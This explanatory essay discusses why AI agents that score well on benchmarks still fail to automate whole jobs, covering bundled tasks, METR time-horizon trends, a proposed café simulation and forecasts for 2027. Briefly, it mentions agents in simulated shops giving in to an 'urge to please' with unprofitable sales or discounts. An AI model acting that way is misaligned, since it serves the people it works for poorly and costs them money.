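Epoch AI argues in an essay that real tasks come in bundles that are hard to separate, so an agent that can do nearly everything in a job may still be unable to take it over.

One weak task can greatly reduce an agent's chance of completing a larger job. Suppose a manager's week has ten tasks, all of which have to go right, and an agent succeeds 99% of the time on nine of them and 50% of the time on the tenth. It would average 94% on a benchmark made from these tasks, but would get through the whole week without a failure only 46% of the time. Perfecting the nine easy tasks would raise that to 50%, while bringing the weak one up to 99% would raise it to 90%.

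Such weak links are likely because AI systems' abilities vary so much between fields. Chess programs of the early 1990s could not have run a café, yet a rough calculation by Tamay Besiroglu, cited in the essay, suggests they would already have had time horizons of hours or days.

The agent can do the nine tasks and a person the tenth if the tasks are separable. Companies have long reorganised work to suit new machines, and the café already divides its work this way, since people make the coffee. But the bread order depends on what the barista knows about tomorrow's customers, so whoever places it needs to talk to the barista or do the barista's job. Splitting work into small pieces also creates more information to pass on and makes it harder to tell which piece caused a bad result.

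The bundling argument explains why high test scores haven't led to the automation of whole jobs, but it doesn't identify the weak task or explain why the agent is bad at it. In a café, the weak task might be remembering orders, bargaining with wholesalers or noticing that there is no stove. The essay's benchmark figures are out of date, but the bundling argument doesn't depend on them.

### An experiment to separate the model from its set-up

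Most of the evidence from real shops can't settle these disagreements, because the companies changed the model, the tools and the instructions at about the same time. A better experiment would change them separately in a simulated café, where researchers could run the same year many times.

The basic version would give the agent email, a bank account and a short instruction to make a profit. The researchers could then add four kinds of help, each aimed at one proposed cause:

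- an automatic record of stock and past orders, for memory;
- a fact sheet about the kitchen, staff and regular customers, for missing context;
- a daily prompt to look for problems and deadlines, for initiative;
- a compulsory check of costs before any sale or discount, for the urge to please.

Switching each on or off gives 16 combinations. Running each combination five times with each of two models would take 160 simulated years. The model fees would be about $73,000 at the prices Andon Labs reported for a year of Vending-Bench 2 with GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

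People should also run the café through the same text interface, with the same tools and no view of the premises. A full year would take each person about 27 hours at the pace of the one person who tried the original Vending-Bench, so a group of ten or twenty would be affordable.

If people also lost money in the basic version, the set-up would be a likely cause. If people made money there while the agents didn't, the agents would lack something that people have, and the four kinds of help would show what it was. For example, a large improvement from the stock record would support Hanna Petersson's explanation of the napkins. If the agents had all four kinds of help and still did much worse than people, that would point to a limit of the models, or at least one that this help doesn't fix.

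The researchers would have to write the fact sheet and the rules before seeing any agent fail, and then test the same setup on a different business. Otherwise they could add a rule about eggs after the first run and credit the harness for something a person had noticed.

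## Is the gap closing?

Agents are clearly getting better at messy work. Between autumn 2025 and November 2026, the best success rate on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects rose from 2.5% to 41.3%, and record balances on Vending-Bench 2 also kept rising. Whether the gap is closing depends on how fast agents are improving on messy work compared with clean work, which is harder to tell.

### A fixed delay or a growing one?

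As an invented example, suppose agents have a time horizon of 16 hours on clean tasks and one hour on messy tasks, and the clean horizon doubles every four months. The messy horizon might double just as fast or take eight months.

| Months from now | Clean tasks | Messy tasks, doubling every 4 months | Messy tasks, doubling every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 hours | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 8 | 64 hours | 4 hours | 2 hours |
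| 16 | 256 hours | 16 hours | 4 hours |
| 24 | 1,024 hours | 64 hours | 8 hours |

If agents' time horizon is 16 hours on clean tasks and one hour on messy ones, and both double every four months, the difference grows from 15 hours to 960 in two years. But the delay stays at 16 months between reaching a given horizon on clean tasks and reaching it on messy ones, because a 16-fold gap is four doublings of four months each. If the messy-task horizon doubles only every eight months, the delay grows from 16 months to 28 over the same two years.

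Success rates can't go above 100%, so once agents get nearly all the clean tasks right, any further progress on messy work narrows the gap in percentage points, even if the time lag is growing. METR measured the slower rise in maintainers' acceptance of agents' patches in percentage points, and on only five models.

### Messier tasks improved at a similar rate

The best early evidence for a fixed delay comes from Kwa and colleagues, who found that agents improved at similar rates on the messier and tidier halves of METR's longer tasks. They saw no sign that progress on the messier half was levelling off.

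The time-horizon data are better suited to measuring growth than the horizon of any one model. Every model attempts the same tasks, so unusually easy tasks would make all the horizons too long but hardly change the growth rate. The growth rate also barely depends on the success rate used to define the horizon. Between 2019 and early 2025, the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204.

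However, even the messier half of the tasks lacked much of what makes ordinary jobs messy. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that progress may be meaningfully slower on the work needed to automate a software engineer's job.

Growth rates are also hard to compare between benchmarks because they depend on how researchers estimate the time humans need for each task. For models released in 2024, the horizon doubled about every 143 days on METR's tasks but about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the SWE-bench Verified times, which are estimates for engineers who already know the code, may be especially short for easy problems.

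Suppose, for example, that an easy problem takes a contractor 30 minutes and a hard one takes 240 minutes, which is three doublings. For an engineer who knows the code, the estimated times are 5 and 160 minutes, which is five doublings. A model that progresses from the easy problem to the hard one has improved by the same amount either way, but its horizon would appear to double five times instead of three if it were measured with the engineer's times.

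### Fields that started far behind

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025, applied the same idea to nine existing benchmarks from other fields. METR combined published scores with measured or estimated human times to work out what horizon each model would need to get its score, and ran almost no new tests. Where only an overall score was available, METR assumed that success fell with task length as steeply as on its own tasks.

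| Field | 50% horizon in 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions and maths contests | About 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Measured by a different method | Doubling about every 20 months |
| Answering questions about videos | Not meaningful, because longer videos were hardly more difficult | Not measured |

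In computer use, the gap looks like a fixed delay. A gap of 40 to 100 times is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or roughly two years at four months per doubling, and METR also put the delay at about two years. The cause may have been inaccurate mouse clicks, which accounted for 75% of the failures on one of the two computer-use benchmarks and which developers could fix without making the model better at planning. But agents were also far behind on the other benchmark, where they could read the structure of the web page, so poor clicking may not be the whole explanation.

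Self-driving is the only entry in the table that doesn't come from a benchmark, and it improved much more slowly than the rest. One company's cars are weak evidence about office work, since driving depends on cameras and reaction times and allows very few mistakes. But the result is a reason not to assume that everything doubles every few months.

METR acknowledged that its choice of benchmarks could make progress look faster than it is. Researchers may tend to publish benchmarks in fields where models are about to improve, and tasks that are easy to run and score are also easy to train on. METR didn't know how large the gap between benchmarks and real tasks was. It also didn't know whether real tasks were harder by a constant factor or whether models were improving on them at a different rate.

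### METR's November 2026 update

METR has since added much longer tasks to its collection, along with open-ended ones that require judgment. Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons on the tasks with checkable answers were doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. The time horizons of the best public models had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, these models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried them.

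The results were weaker on tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

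The models had still improved. METR rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This rating seems to conflict with the verdict that no design was useful. Perhaps a design can be acceptable work without being one that METR would want to run.

These ratings show that models are getting better at designing tests, but not how fast. The step from "clearly below" to "borderline above" could equal one doubling of the time horizon or five, so it can't be compared with the 3.6-month figure. The bar also reflects what METR's researchers find useful. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

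METR could make the two kinds of task more comparable by asking people to design tests in two hours, eight hours or a week. Researchers could then rank these designs alongside a model's, without knowing who or what had made each one. If the model's designs were about as good as those people made in eight hours, it would have something like an eight-hour time horizon for this work. METR could repeat the exercise with each new model.

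### What OpenAI's employees ask agents to do

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post published two days before METR's update, describes how the company's researchers use coding agents and where the agents' performance is uneven. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI found that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original collection.

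*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, the long computing jobs in which a model learns, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model.

Technical difficulty probably explains part of the gap between OpenAI's tasks and METR's, because the two extremes don't fit a simple division between clean and messy work. Agents did much better at watching over a training run than at inference code, even though watching over a run seems to need more judgment. Inference code is technically difficult, but a program can usually measure whether it runs correctly and how fast.

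A 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours suggests a 50% horizon between two and three hours, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours. At METR's latest growth rate, a tenfold gap corresponds to a delay of about a year. METR's own measurements suggest a similar delay, since it estimated a horizon of about two and a quarter hours for GPT-5, which was released in August 2025.

But the gap may partly reflect whose time METR and OpenAI each count. METR counts the time newcomers need, and in its small experiment they took 5 to 18 times as long as regular maintainers. If OpenAI's two to four hours is the time one of its own researchers would need, an outsider might take 10 to 72 hours. That could explain the whole tenfold difference, even if agents were equally good at both kinds of work.

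The figure also looks low next to OpenAI's September announcement. In an earlier post in the same series, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), the company reported that it had built an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Both results can be true, because an agent may finish a three-day job that somebody has specified carefully and supervises, and still fail more than half of the shorter jobs it has to do alone.

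### The argument that the gap is widening

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that agents' performance on real work is falling further behind their performance on benchmarks. At OpenAI, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

For the comparison, Naam estimated horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, rather than using horizons METR had measured. This gave 26.7 hours for the best model on 1 September, which is 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI's internal work and 177 times his estimate for Google's. Those ratios imply that agents reached 80% success only on tasks of up to about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

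Naam's 26.7 hours is for 80% success, whereas METR's 27 hours is for 50%. If the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons in METR's original study still holds, its 27 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of roughly 4.5 to 7 hours, which is 22 to 34 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Naam finds similar ratios, 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google, when he compares each company's internal result with the estimate for the same model. A gap of about 30 times is therefore easier to defend than one of 133.

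That is still much larger than the tenfold gap at 50% success, so agents seem to be especially unreliable on OpenAI's shorter tasks. One possible reason is that some of the tasks are impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If one task in ten were impossible regardless of length, an agent would have to succeed on 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. On a curve with a slope of 0.6, which is typical of METR's tasks, this would shorten the 80% horizon by more than half without any change in the agent's ability.

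Naam has shown that the gap is large, but not that it is widening. The evidence on growth is thinner because it covers only four months at one company, and employees' requests can change as agents improve. OpenAI reported in September that its agents were handling increasingly complex tasks and succeeding more often. If researchers keep handing over harder jobs of the same length, the horizon on those jobs will grow slowly even when the models are improving quickly. METR's tasks don't change in this way between updates.

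### How reliable is the trend on clean tasks?

If the horizon on clean tasks is growing more slowly than it appears, messy work may not be falling behind. The measurements have become much less precise as models have approached the limits of METR's task collection. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is 3.6 doublings above the lower end, which is 13 months of progress at the latest growth rate.

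Cotra, who works for METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. The March result made this seem much too low, and Cotra raised the guess to over 100 hours for the kinds of software task in METR's collection. The best measurement in November was 27 hours, close to the original prediction, but it came from new and harder tasks, so it doesn't show which forecast was better.

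*How to game the METR plot* argues that the 2025 trend depended heavily on the 14 tasks that take people between one and four hours. Most tasks of around that length are cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning exercises, and their descriptions are public. An AI developer could buy or create training material for those skills and raise its models' time horizon with little improvement in other skills.

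The essay shows that a company could do this, but not that any did. Developers have commercial reasons to train models in both fields, though, so time horizons could have grown faster than general ability without anyone trying to cheat. This problem should be smaller now that METR has added more long tasks.

The flat stretch that Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes would also make progress look too fast while the best models were crossing it, because a small improvement can carry a model across the whole range. But the best models had already passed 30 minutes by early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 59 minutes, so the flat stretch can't explain the growth from one hour to 27 hours.

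Outside software, time horizons may not suit some kinds of work. METR found that the price of a freelance programming job did not predict whether the model o1 could do it, just as length did not predict failure on the Remote Labor Index. For such work, the success rate on a fixed set of tasks is a better measure of progress.

### What each side expects in 2027

METR's July 2025 comparison gives a general reason to expect agents' performance on messy work to catch up. METR thought that within five years agents might be able to do tasks that take humans days or weeks, even in fields where in 2025 they could do only tasks that take humans seconds or minutes.

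The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects much faster progress in AI research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. A company with such AI would rather keep only its AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. As recently as August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the forecasters, gave such AI only an even chance of arriving before 2029. OpenAI's target for an automated researcher is March 2028.

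Lifland and colleagues changed their forecast because METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If that is right, agents are already very useful in AI research, which is one kind of messy work. But the estimate doesn't show that agents could do the research alone, because a researcher can work much faster with agents that often fail, as long as the failures are easy to spot.

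Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist about to join the University of California, Berkeley, is more cautious. He told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed METR's more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. He added that a fuller understanding would take much more work. The usual reason for doubt is that reinforcement learning is hard to use where no program can check the answer. For example, it may take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice.

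If this argument is right, progress on messy work should be slower but should not stop. The rapid rise in Remote Labor Index scores is evidence against the strongest form of the argument, but evaluators can judge a freelance project as soon as it is finished, which is rarely possible with a research direction.

Kapoor's reported comments include no date or number, but one could test the disagreement with OpenAI's figures. If the horizon on its employees' tasks grows tenfold in a year, as METR's clean horizon has been doing, success on tasks of two to four hours should rise from 46% to somewhere between 75% and 85% by November 2027. If the horizon only doubles, it should rise to around 55% to 60%. These ranges assume that success falls with task length about as fast as on METR's tasks, or a little more gradually. OpenAI would also have to give the new models the same tasks as before, because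 its employees will probably be asking for harder work by then.
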